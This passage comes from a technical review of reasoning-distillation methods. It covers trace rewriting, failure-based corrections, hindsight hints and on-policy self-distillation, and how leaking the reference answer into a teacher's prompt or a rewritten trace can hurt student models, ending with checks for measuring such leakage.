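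A frozen copy of the untrained student then reads the question, the passages and each candidate trace, including the original draft, and gives an answer. The program discards candidates that lead the copy to a wrong answer. It ranks the rest by the probability the copy assigns to the right answer. If every repair fails, the student trains on the answer with no trace.

From 4,000 MuSiQue training questions, this process produced 1,813 revised drafts, 253 correct drafts left unchanged, 1,004 repairs and 621 bare answers. Each repair appeared four times in the training data. Li and colleagues compared this process with other ways of using the same questions. HotpotQA is a third benchmark that requires linking facts across passages, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

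| Training on MuSiQue | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% | 50.3% | 62.3% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Student's own correct traces | 42.6% | 52.1% | 51.2% | 62.7% |
| STaR-style rewriting | 51.0% | 61.3% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Answer-blind traces, chosen by NLL | 54.6% | 60.0% | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| Answer-blind traces, chosen by RSR | 56.8% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 57.7% |
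| Answer-blind traces, chosen by LARK | 53.9% | 63.0% | 60.7% | 60.3% |
| MBT-R | 57.9% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 62.0% |
| REDIST | 58.4% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

NLL, RSR and LARK are scores used to choose the trace that should teach the student best from several that Qwen3-14B wrote without seeing the answer. MBT-R, a form of "metacognitive behavioural tuning", is the closest rival to REDIST. Like REDIST, it rewrites the student's drafts and uses the answer to correct failed ones, but it imposes a fixed structure on the reasoning and keeps every rewrite.

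The first three benchmarks have 1,000 test questions each, so their 95% confidence intervals are about six points wide. The half-point lead over MBT-R on MuSiQue is therefore little evidence of a real difference, while the 5.3-point lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA is more convincing.

The STaR-style student did about as well on 2WikiMultiHopQA as the students trained on answer-blind traces, even though some of its training traces openly mentioned the supplied answer. This is weak evidence that leakage does less harm when the answer is in the passages. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the STaR-style data covered 3,671 questions and the answer-blind data 2,477, and different models wrote the traces.

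### Why the rankings change between benchmarks

All four students that Li and colleagues tested scored higher on MuSiQue when trained only on answers than when trained on their own traces, but lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The researchers suggest that answer-only training teaches a model to go straight from the question and passages to an answer, while traces also teach it to connect the facts, a skill that carries over to other questions.

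Another of their experiments supports this more directly. They kept the REDIST traces fixed and changed only which tokens counted in the training loss. When only the answer tokens counted, the student still scored 57.3% on MuSiQue, close to the full method's 58.4%. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA, its score fell from 68.6% to 41.7%, well below that of the untrained model. Testing only on MuSiQue would have missed almost all of this damage. Most of the gain on MuSiQue, the source benchmark, thus seems to come from learning to give its answers, while transfer depends on learning to write the reasoning.

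Traces don't always transfer better than answers. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2WikiMultiHopQA instead, training on answers alone beat training on the student's own traces, both on the source benchmark (69.8% to 59.9%) and on transfer to MuSiQue (48.2% to 38.7%). REDIST still came first on both, with 72.7% and 53.6%. The result depends on which questions the student learns from and how good the traces are.

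Part of any gain over the untrained model may also come from learning to finish in the right format. The student had to finish within 1,024 tokens, and when the test required a closed answer tag, a Qwen model's output scored zero without one.

### A selection score that could reward leakage

REDIST's reader ranks traces higher when they make the correct answer easy to recover. This is a reasonable way to check that a trace contains the necessary facts, but a trace that gives the answer away would also pass. In the shop problem, a trace that opens with "The customer bought 6 notebooks" would make 6 almost certain, so it could outrank a trace that derives the answer.

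The posterior distribution from the discussion of hidden traces makes the gap clearer. If *c* is the reasoning before the final answer, its posterior probability is proportional to

P(*c* | *q*) × P(*a* | *q*, *c*).

The first factor is the chance that the model would write this reasoning from the question alone. The second is the chance that it would then give the right answer. For REDIST, *q* includes the passages, and the reader ranks traces by the second factor only, so the score does not penalize a trace that the student could never have found by itself.

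Parts of the method limit the danger. Li and colleagues discard candidates with phrases such as "the answer is", which catches only outright leakage. The original draft is also a candidate, so a rewrite has to score higher to replace it. And because the answer has to come from the passages, even a trace that works backwards may point the student to the right facts. Still, a revision scored higher with the reader than the original for 88% of the correct drafts, even though the revisions barely changed the text. The rewriter is told to give the final relationship "as a natural factual statement", and adding one could raise the score without improving the reasoning.

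The score is also a poor predictor of how much a student learns from a trace. Li and colleagues tested seven rewriters, and Gemma4-26B-A4B had the highest rate of successful repairs at 62.15%, just ahead of Qwen3-14B at 61.78%. Yet students trained on Gemma's traces scored 62.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, while those trained on Qwen's scored 68.6%. They acknowledge that recovering the answer doesn't prove that each step is correct or that the student will benefit.

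Another test shows that repairs help, but it doesn't rule out harm from leakage. Without repairs, the student trained on its original failed drafts followed by the correct answer, and its score on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 68.6% to 62.6%. The reasoning in those drafts could contradict the answer, so almost any competent repair should do better. A better control would use repairs that the same rewriter made without seeing the answer. It would also help to compare how early the answer appears in the traces the reader chose and in those it rejected.

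### How much of the attempt to keep

The best amount of editing may depend on how the student fails. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) sample five answers from the student for each mathematics problem and sort its failures into three kinds.

| Failure | Pattern in five attempts | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | At least three wrong, and at least 80% of the wrong answers agree | Challenge the mistaken idea from several angles |
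| Inconsistent | At least three wrong, with less agreement | Supply a structured method |
| Sporadic | One or two wrong | Make the smallest possible repair |

The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, receives the correct answer and one failed attempt. It writes five candidate corrections, each containing a short diagnosis, the part of the attempt before the first error, and a new continuation. The program drops candidates with the wrong final answer. For the Llama-3.1-8B student, this left a usable correction for 62,740 of 63,062 problems, so the correctness filter eliminated very few problems.

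The program then chooses the candidate whose first eight sentences after the cut are most probable to the student, given the question and the kept text but not the answer. This is nearly the reverse of REDIST's test. The score estimates P(*e* | *q*, *u*), the numerator of the ratio for an edited trace, so it should be lower for a trace that jumps suddenly to the answer. The student has the most trouble with the first words after a cut. Over 200 examples, its average log-probability per token fell from about −0.85 to −3.5 at the cut (a drop in typical probability from 43% to 3%) and recovered within about 25 tokens.

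Zhu and colleagues compared the full method with two simpler ones on the same problems, using one correct trace per problem. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's traces from the question alone | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| Corrections chosen at random | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| Corrections most probable to the student | 79.0% | 80.0% |

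Corrections written with the answer in view therefore did better than traces the same teacher wrote without seeing it. On Llama, most of the advantage came from selecting among corrections rather than from the editing itself. The training format also differed, because 90% of the correction examples showed the student its failed attempt along with the question, and it won't have that attempt in use. The comparison shows that editing, selection and training format together worked better than fresh traces, but not that knowing the answer was harmless.

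Keeping as much of the student's attempt as possible can hurt results. When Zhu and colleagues used one minimal-edit prompt for every kind of failure, the Llama average fell from 79.0% to 72.9%, below the 75.9% for answer-blind traces. If a student's whole approach is wrong, preserving most of it may produce a trace that is correct but unhelpful.

A correction can also keep the student's text without building on it. In one example, the student correctly works out that a 30% raise on 20 dollars an hour gives 26 dollars. The correction keeps this line, then starts again from the given facts and calculates the 26 dollars a second time.

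Cutting a trace at its first error sometimes puts the cut in the wrong place. In an audit of 50 traces, Zhu and colleagues judged 44 cuts accurate, four too early and two too late. A late cut leaves the error in the text that the student learns to reproduce. When they moved 12% of the cuts by one step, chose again among the same corrections and retrained, the average fell only from 80.0% to 79.7%. Because the corrections themselves stayed the same, this test covers only the effect on selection.

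### Using the failure but not its text

A failed attempt can also be used to find out what went wrong and then discarded. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for software agents, which are models that fix reported problems in a code repository by reading files, editing them and running tests. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, compares a failed run with the correct code change and writes a hint of two or three sentences. The agent then starts again with the hint added to the problem description, and successful runs become training data.

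On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such problems, Qwen2.5-72B solved 51.2% after this training, against 44.0% after training on its unhinted successes. When Wang and colleagues inserted the same kind of hint in the middle of a run, the figure was 47.2%. With a second model, GLM-4.5-Air, the figures were 42.0% for early hints and 41.0% for late ones.

This is evidence against inserting hints midway, as SPLICE does. But Wang and colleagues partly blame the effort an agent wastes before a late hint arrives, and SPLICE deletes the text after the last constructive paragraph, which keeps much of the wasted effort out of the student's training data. A proof is also easier to cut back than a long series of commands and file edits. The better position for a hint may well depend on the task.

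Wang and colleagues call their hinted runs on-policy because the agent writes every step itself, but the hint in the prompt makes them off-policy. Even short hints can leak a lot. In one problem, the user asks for a new argument called `suffixes` in a function of pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The hint gives the name as `result_names` and includes the default values. Nobody could infer that name from the request, which uses `suffixes` throughout. The hint makes a badly specified task solvable, but an agent trained on the run with the hint removed would learn to ignore the name the user asked for.

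*Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat*, an anonymous conference submission, describes a method that trains the student on both its failed attempt and the replacement. A much stronger model criticises the student's wrong answer and rewrites it, repeating until the answer and format are right. The student is then trained by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the rewrite relative to the original. Further fine-tuning on the corrected solutions is optional. The training set has only about 700 arithmetic problems, which a strong model can solve without being given the answers, so it has little need to work backwards from them.

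The results are mixed. On the school word problems of GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 83.1% to 88.6% with DeepSeek-R1 as the rewriter and to 88.3% with Amazon's Nova Premier. On AIME 2024, where a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, the score fell from 30.0% to 26.7% with DeepSeek-R1 and 23.3% with Nova Premier. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so these falls amount to one and two problems. On AIME 2025, the score rose with one rewriter and fell with the other. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose from 48.6% to over 90% on GSM8K, but it had often failed to follow the test's format before training, so much of that improvement may be unrelated to reasoning.

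## Correcting each token with a teacher that has seen the solution

The methods described so far all produce a new text for the student to learn, whereas on-policy self-distillation trains the student on its own attempt. The student writes the attempt, and a copy of the student with the solution in its prompt assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's. In effect, the copy rewrites the whole attempt, but only as probabilities, so a developer can't read the rewrite or put it through a correctness filter.

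The method is attractive because it corrects each token separately, whereas reinforcement learning gives the whole attempt a single score. It also trains on on-policy text and does not need a larger model running alongside the student.

### One training step

OPSD, which Zhao, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), works as follows.

1. The student writes one response to the question without the solution, up to 1,024 tokens long.
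2. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, receives the question, a reference solution and a request to solve the problem in its own way. The student's response follows, as if the teacher had written it.
3. At each position in the response, the teacher gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. It generates no text, so a single pass covers the whole response.
4. The student gives its own probabilities at the same positions, from the question and its response so far.
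5. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher stays fixed.

At each position, the gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *T*(*v*) log [*T*(*v*) / *S*(*v*)],

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, *T*(*v*) is the teacher's probability and *S*(*v*) the student's. The loss is the average of *D* over the response.

This example returns to the shop problem, with a vocabulary of only three words and invented probabilities. The student has written "The real bill is 12 dollars higher" and is about to start the next sentence.

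| Next word | Student | Teacher | Contribution to *D* | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 50% | 25% | −0.17 | 40.9% |
| Wait | 30% | 5% | −0.09 | 24.5% |
| Swapping | 20% | 70% | 0.88 | 34.6% |

The divergence is about 0.61. A model gives each word a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities, and the derivative of *D* with respect to a word's score is *S*(*v*) − *T*(*v*). One step of size 1 therefore lowers the scores of "So" and "Wait" by 0.25 each and raises the score of "Swapping" by 0.5. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes weights that all positions share.

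The correction is partly useful here. "Swapping" begins the derivation that a student could have found from the question. But the correction also makes "Wait" less likely, although there was nothing wrong with pausing to check.

Connecting words can also dominate the loss. Zhao and colleagues found much larger divergences on some of them than on mathematical tokens, so they capped each token's contribution to the loss. Without the cap, training became unstable.

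### Execution feedback in place of a solution

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO, which changes what the teacher receives. In programming tasks, the teacher's prompt includes feedback from running the student's code, such as an error message or a failed test. In one example, the student writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher's predictions then differ from the original code at only a few tokens, where the mistake is.

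This kind of feedback reveals much less than a solution does, because the student still has to work out the fix. But if another attempt at the same question succeeded, SDPO puts that attempt in the teacher's prompt instead of the error message. This also lets SDPO run on tasks that return only a pass or a fail. Although the student wrote the successful attempt without help, it still gives the teacher a complete solution to use when correcting the failed one.

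SDPO's teacher also changes during training. It either follows the student slowly, as a moving average of the student's weights, or stays partly tied to the original model.

### The early successes

Both methods did well at first. Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO to train Qwen3-8B on programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6 and reached 48.8%, against 41.2% for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares attempts within a group. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Across science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO's responses were also up to 11 times shorter. GRPO scored higher in a few cases, including biology questions with both models tested.

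Zhao and colleagues tested OPSD on three mathematics competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. The average score of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 37.1% to 42.5% after 100 steps of OPSD, while GRPO's best result was 37.7%. OPSD used one short response per problem, and GRPO used eight responses of up to 16,000 tokens. For the 4B and 8B models, OPSD beats GRPO only if its best checkpoint is used. After 100 steps, OPSD scored 61.4% and 63.4%, slightly below GRPO's best results of 62.7% and 64.0%.

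The choice between Qwen3's two modes turned out to matter a great deal in this set-up. In thinking mode, the model writes a long trace before replying; in direct mode, it replies at once, though often still step by step. Zhao and colleagues had the student write its training responses in direct mode, but ran the teacher and tested the student in thinking mode.

### How the solution leaks through the probabilities

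Suppose the student has just written a token *y*. A simple version of the method scores that token by

log [P(*y* | *q*, *s*, *u*) / P(*y* | *q*, *u*)],

where *q* is the question, *s* the reference solution and *u* the response so far. While teacher and student have the same weights, this is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the solution, which measures how much more likely the token becomes once the solution is in the prompt. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the field, trace the argument to the paper that introduced a method named Anti-SD. The full loss covers the whole vocabulary, but it pushes each word in the direction of this sign.

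In the three-word example, "Swapping" scores +1.25, "So" −0.69 and "Wait" −1.79. "Wait", which expresses doubt, gets the largest penalty. A model with the solution in its prompt has little reason to reconsider, so it gives such words a low probability wherever they appear. But the student may need them when it answers new questions without a solution.

Adding up the scores over a whole response *c* gives

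log [P(*c* | *q*, *s*) / P(*c* | *q*)].

This sum is minus the logarithm of the weight that undid the effect of a hint in the discussion of hidden traces. That weight was small for text that depended on the answer, so the same text gets the highest reward here. By Bayes' rule, the sum equals log P(*s* | *q*, *c*) − log P(*s* | *q*), so the signal favours responses that make the reference solution easy to predict. REDIST's reader had much the same weakness.

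*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that part of the gap between teacher and student can't close, however capable the student is, because it depends on information the student never receives. The paper's example is an agent that completes tasks in simulated apps by writing code. With an instruction in its prompt, the agent fetches a list of music recommendations, counts the artists and submits the most frequent one. After self-distillation, the agent without the instruction kept the short, decisive form of that run but not the choice of what to look up, which had come from the instruction. It queried playlists instead of recommendations, declared the task finished before computing anything, and submitted a variable it had never assigned.

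### Accuracy falls as expressions of doubt disappear

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, tested this in mathematics. They first had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer 100 problems under different prompts and counted how often it used ten words of doubt, including "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps". The model used about 183 of these words per response when its prompt contained no solution, 160 when it contained the solution without the reasoning trace, and 9 when it contained both.

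They then trained the same model with SDPO and with GRPO on about 14,000 problems. With full solutions in the teacher's prompt, SDPO cut accuracy by about 40% on AIME 2024 and by about 15% on AMC 2023, an easier competition. GRPO raised accuracy slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0% on AIME 2024 and from 89.3% to 91.1% on AMC 2023. Removing the reasoning traces from the solutions made SDPO's drop smaller, but the student still ended below its starting point. Fine-tuning on traces written with the solution in view also hurt performance.

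Doubt words and accuracy fell together, so Kim and colleagues tested whether losing the words caused the drop in accuracy. They ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words, even in correct responses. Responses became shorter and accuracy dropped, though less than under SDPO. This is evidence that losing the words lowers accuracy, but the harm may come from losing the checking that usually follows them. Because the drop was smaller than under SDPO, SDPO may also lower accuracy in other ways.

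Updating the teacher to track the student made the problem worse. As the student became more confident, so did the teacher, whose probabilities then made the student even more confident. Even when the teacher was a slow moving average of the student, responses were shorter and the loss was larger than with a frozen teacher.

Kim and colleagues attribute SDPO's success on chemistry and programming to how little those tasks vary. The 2,400 chemistry questions fall into six types, and the test questions come from the same types. The LiveCodeBench experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing, with some of the test cases hidden during training. A student model doesn't need to express as much doubt when the problems are familiar. To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues varied the number of mathematics problems in training. With up to 128, SDPO learned quickly and shortened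 responses by a factor of up to eight. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On unseen competition problems, SDPO hurt performance most when the training set was smallest.

### Thinking models and lost diversity

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models using OPSD itself with full solutions. All five got worse on the three competitions that Zhao and colleagues had used, with relative drops ranging from about 1% to 17%. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they had the student write its training responses in thinking mode.

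| Model | Training responses in direct mode (Zhao and colleagues, after 100 steps) | Training responses in thinking mode (Kaur and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% → 42.5% | 37.2% → 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% → 61.4% | 59.1% → 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% → 63.4% | 63.5% → 57.8% |

The two studies also differ in loss and response length, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the mode. But when Kaur and colleagues switched thinking off during training, Qwen3-4B stayed at 59.0%.

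A separate experiment shows that giving the teacher the solution caused the decline. Kaur and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter student with the 8-billion-parameter model as its teacher. The student started at 37.2%, and its score rose to 39.2% when the teacher had only the question but fell to 35.0% when the teacher also had the solution. Both runs capped training responses at 4,096 tokens, so short training responses can't explain the difference.

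The damage showed mainly when the student was allowed many tokens. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens at test time, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. With limits of 32,000 or more, they did no better and often worse, because they stopped sooner and gained less from the extra tokens.

Kaur and colleagues traced this to forks, points where the reasoning could go several ways. They counted a position as a fork if the teacher gave its most likely token a probability below 25%. Putting the full solution in the teacher's prompt cut the median share of forks from about 8.3% to 3.5% for a thinking model, but the share stayed near 6% for a model tuned to reply directly. Where the student had used words such as "wait", a teacher without the solution raised their probability, while a teacher with the solution lowered it.

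Self-distillation can also raise average accuracy while reducing the number of problems the student solves over repeated attempts. According to Robert and Qader, when Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The teacher's prompt contained a successful attempt drawn at random from the student's own, so it usually took the student's most common approach. That approach became even more common, and rare approaches that also worked began to disappear. Such a student may be worse than the original for a developer who plans to sample many attempts or continue with reinforcement learning.

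### What the teacher may receive

If the solution causes the harm, a developer can show the teacher less of it or show it something else. Several experiments compare these options, and Robert and Qader describe two, one by Kara and Ersoy and one by the developers of the DOPD method.

| In the teacher's prompt | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Kaur and colleagues | Student stays close to the original at long response lengths |
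| Full solution | Kaur and colleagues | Larger gains at short lengths, clear losses at long ones |
| Final answer only, larger teacher | DOPD | 59.5, against 63.0 with no extra information |
| Step-by-step hints without the calculations, larger teacher | DOPD | 71.3, against 63.0 with no extra information |
| Critique aligned with the student's attempt | Kara and Ersoy | 5.3 points above a teacher with the full solution |
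| Execution feedback or a successful attempt | Hübotter and colleagues | 48.8%, against 41.2% for GRPO |

The aligned critique is similar to the edits in the previous section. A critic model copies the student's correct steps word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones, in the student's style. With this text in its prompt, the teacher changes its probabilities mainly at the mistakes. A reference solution usually uses a different method or different wording, so putting it in the prompt instead changes the probabilities almost everywhere, including in steps that were already right.

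Robert and Qader propose a general rule from robotics. Giving the teacher extra information is safe if the student could work it out from what it will have when deployed, and harmful if the student has to assume it. For example, a driving program can learn from a teacher that has a map of the surrounding cars, because the program can work out their positions from its own camera. By this rule, they rank the final answer as the riskiest thing to give a teacher.

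Kaur and colleagues' results don't fit that ranking well, since the answer alone did less harm than the full solution. The mutual information argument suggests this is because a bare answer changes the probability of few tokens before the end of a response, while a worked solution changes the wording and order of every step. Affecting so few tokens also limits what the answer can teach. The DOPD figures come from a test of general knowledge in Chinese and from a larger teacher, so they don't settle the matter either.

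### Audits of what the solution adds

In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, the teacher had two advantages over the student, the solution and thinking mode. A gain over the original model could come from either, and none of the comparisons above separates them. In autumn 2026, two audits did so by training with teachers that were not given the solution.

For *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) wrote six versions of the teacher's extra information for each of 5,319 problems. All six ended in the same answer but gave different amounts of reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on direct-mode responses with each version, then tested it in thinking mode on new problems of the same kind. The original model scored about 80% on this test.

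| In the teacher's prompt | Average length in tokens | Gain after 100 steps, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0 | 1.8 |
| Answer to a different problem | 13 | 1.7 |
| Answer | 13 | 2.4 |
| Central idea | 76 | 2.2 |
| Key points | 284 | 2.8 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.1 |
| Summary | 841 | 2.5 |
| Full reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.4 |

The student made more than half of the best gain when the teacher had no extra information, and even giving the teacher a wrong answer did no visible harm. The polished solution added 1.3 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for making six comparisons. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the full trace added 2 points after 50 steps. By 100 steps, that student scored below the original model, as did the students trained with the answer alone or with no extra information.

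When Zhang and colleagues had the students write their training responses in thinking mode, with the same problems and solutions, training made both model families worse instead of better. This agrees with the contrast between Zhao's results and Kaur's. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the mode, because the training loss still covered only the first 1,024 tokens, which are a much smaller share of the longer responses.

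The same audit complicates the explanation based on doubt. Seeing the solution lowered the teacher's probability for words such as "wait" in both modes, but performance fell in only one. Excluding those words from the training loss had little effect on the student's use of them or its accuracy. That test used direct-mode responses, where there was no collapse to prevent, so it doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' penalty experiment, but it suggests that protecting a list of words won't be enough.

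*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) reports a broader audit at Meta. Putting the solution in the prompt raised the teacher's accuracy from 1% to 64% on 44 problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all 12 attempts. The teacher could also continue correctly from a point just after a mistake. But when asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far, it recognised only 13% to 26% of the faulty ones, and the solution lowered this rate for the two larger models. A teacher can evidently use the solution to reach the right result without locating the student's error.

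The token probabilities were no better at finding errors. If they could find them, the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities should be larger on wrong attempts than on right ones. In most settings, the gap distinguished wrong attempts from right ones about as well as chance, whether or not the teacher had seen the solution.

Qiu and Agarwal then compared students whose teachers differed only in whether they had the solution. The teachers ran in thinking mode, and the students wrote and answered in direct mode. After 20 steps, students whose teacher had the solution led by one to two points. After 100 steps, students whose teacher did not have it led by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for the 8-billion one. For the smallest model, the difference was too small to be sure of. They call the effect reasoning arbitrage, because the student in direct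 mode picks up habits that the same model already has in thinking mode.

When teacher and student both use thinking mode, a teacher without the solution is identical to the student at the start, so the loss is zero and the student doesn't change. Any change that occurs when the teacher has the solution must therefore come from the solution. In this setting, the standard method left all three models 1.9 to 3.6 points below where they started. Zhao and colleagues' gains are real, but these audits suggest that much of the improvement came from transfer between two modes of the same model.

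### A finance study with an empty hint

Yu and Gorlla (*How Much Does the Hint Matter?*, 2026) corrected only the part of the attempt where the student went wrong. Their student, GPT-OSS-20B, works on finance problems that depend on choosing the right accounting convention. After a failure, a frozen copy of the model receives the attempt and the correct answer, quotes the first faulty step and writes a short critique. The program cuts the attempt just before that step. The student writes 100 more tokens from there, and the teacher, which has the critique but no solution, scores them.

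Accuracy on 238 test problems rose from 69.2% to 72.2%. A teacher with full reference solutions raised accuracy to 70.4%, while ordinary fine-tuning on those solutions lowered it to 62.5%. When Yu and Gorlla replaced every critique with the same sentence, "Your mistake is conceptual," accuracy was 72.5%. Critiques from a model with six times as many parameters did no better than the student's own.

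The hint's specific content was therefore unnecessary here, but the answer still influenced the training. The copy used the answer to find the faulty step, and the teacher's prompt identified that step as the point where the original attempt went wrong, so even the empty hint came with information about where to do something different. Giving the teacher the same hint at randomly chosen steps would show how much the location matters.

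The effects are also small. Each pass through the data yielded about 25 usable failures, and the 95% intervals for the trained and untrained models overlap. Yu and Gorlla suggest that a model of this size already has the conventions in its weights but fails to choose the right one. If so, a student that lacks the necessary knowledge would probably need a hint that contains actual information.

### Remedies at the level of the token

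Some remedies keep the solution but reduce its influence on the teacher's probabilities. AR-OPD, as Robert and Qader describe it, runs the teacher twice, once with the full solution and once with only the first half of the trace. The target lies between the two results:

target = *H* + 0.6 (*F* − *H*),

where *H* is the probability with half the trace and *F* the probability with the full solution. Suppose the teacher gives "Wait" 5% with the full solution and 25% with half the trace. The target is then 13%, and a student that started at 30% loses less of its habit of checking. The method reduced the number of shortcuts in the student's reasoning by more than 20%. A related method, ATESD, adjusts the share of the trace in the teacher's prompt as the student improves, and gained one to two points over standard OPSD.

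Purified OPSD is meant to subtract the part of the signal that comes from the solution alone. It runs the teacher again with the solution but without the question. If a token is just as likely under that prompt, the teacher was probably copying it, and the method discounts it. The method also ties the target to the original model's probabilities given only the question. Qiu and Agarwal tested it with both teacher and student in thinking mode, where the standard method had lowered accuracy. Models trained with Purified OPSD scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the original models. OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 55.8% before training, 58.5% after Purified OPSD, and 52.4% after training on the standard target with the same loss. This is the best evidence so far that a solution in the teacher's prompt can help a thinking model, because without the solution the method would not have updated the model at all.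 The gains are modest for a method that runs the frozen model three times.

*Edit, Don't Imitate* (Ye, Deng and colleagues, 2026) changes the teacher's instructions instead. The students solve geometry problems from diagrams, and the teacher receives a description of the diagram, a reference solution and the student's wrong attempt. The prompt asks for the smallest edits that would correct the attempt. The teacher still only scores the existing text, without writing the edits, and the loss includes only tokens to which it gives a lower probability than the student did. In one attempt of 515 tokens, an ordinary teacher with the description marked down 224 tokens, many of them in correct passages. With the minimal-edit prompt, the teacher mostly marked down the phrase where the student had mistaken one side of the triangle for another. Over all of training, about 2% of the tokens in wrong attempts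 entered the loss.

On Geometry3K, a set of such problems, a 2-billion-parameter student rose from 32.1% to 55.4% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and to 49.8% with a frozen copy of itself as the teacher. Ordinary distillation from the larger teacher, with the description in its prompt, reached 48.7%. Part of the advantage may come from the reinforcement learning that Ye and colleagues also used on the correct attempts, which reached 44.7% on its own. Their task also suits the method, because the description contains only what is visible in the diagram, so the student can learn to recover it. The method therefore satisfies Robert and Qader's rule better than most uses of a worked solution do.

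Su and colleagues drop the goal of matching the teacher. When most of an agent's attempts at a task fail, another model reads them along with a reference run and writes a short instruction. The agent tries again with the instruction in its prompt, and ordinary reinforcement learning makes the successful runs more likely. The instruction stays in the prompt during the update, which avoids the mismatch that destabilised training for Liao and colleagues. The loss has no term that trains the agent to behave the same way without the instruction.

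The agent still improves when the instruction is removed, apparently because most of each successful run didn't depend on it. Su and colleagues measured how much the instruction raised the probability of each action. In 78% of the successful runs on tasks the original model couldn't solve, exactly one action accounted for a fifth or more of the total effect. The rest of the run was mostly work the agent might have done anyway, such as repairing a date format. In tests with three models on two benchmarks, this method always beat plain GRPO, by 7% to 58% of GRPO's average score.

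## Measuring how far the answer shaped a trace

Before paying for training, a developer can estimate how much the answer influenced a batch of rewritten traces. Most of the checks are meaningful only in comparison with a control batch of traces that the same model wrote for the same problems without seeing the answer. The table lists the checks from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What it requires | What it catches | What it misses |
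|---|---|---|---|
| Search for phrases such as "the hint" | The text | Open references to the prompt | Leaks that the rewriter doesn't mention |
| Position of the answer in the trace | The text, the answer and a blind batch | Answers stated before any derivation | Steps chosen to fit an unstated answer |
| Language-model judge | One call per trace | The answer in another form, such as 1/2 for 0.5 | Whatever its instructions leave out |
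| Token probabilities with and without the answer | A model whose probabilities are available | Influence on the choice of each word | Shifts that leave the model equally uncertain |
| Forced answers from partial traces | Several model runs per trace | Early steps that imply the answer | Leaks on problems the reader can solve unaided |

Phrase searches produce false alarms as well as misses. *IdeaAnchor* (2026), which trains models to turn research papers into new ideas, audits outputs that a model wrote with the reference material in its prompt. Without any protection, the outputs leaked completely. With structured prompts, most of the outputs the detector still flagged were false alarms, and the true leak rate was at most 2% for five of the six strategies. These figures count copied information, so they don't measure subtler influence.

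### The answer-first rate

Lee and colleagues measure where the correct answer first appears in a trace. For a trace *c*, pos(*c*) is the position of the answer's first mention, as a fraction of the length of the reasoning. The answer-first rate of a batch is the share of traces with pos(*c*) < 0.2.

Here is a made-up batch of five problems, with positions and lengths in tokens.

| Problem | Blind trace | Position | Answer-conditioned trace | Position |
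|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 of 2,000 | 0.65 | 45 of 1,500 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 240 of 2,400 | 0.10 | 90 of 1,800 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1,500 of 3,000 | 0.50 | 250 of 2,500 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 640 of 800 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1,600 of 4,000 | 0.40 | 1,200 of 2,000 | 0.60 |

The answer-first rate is 1 in 5 (20%) for the blind traces and 3 in 5 (60%) for the others, a difference of 40 points. Problem 2 counts as answer-first in both columns. It may be so easy that the model solves it at once and spends the rest of the trace checking, or its answer may be a small number that also appears in the working.

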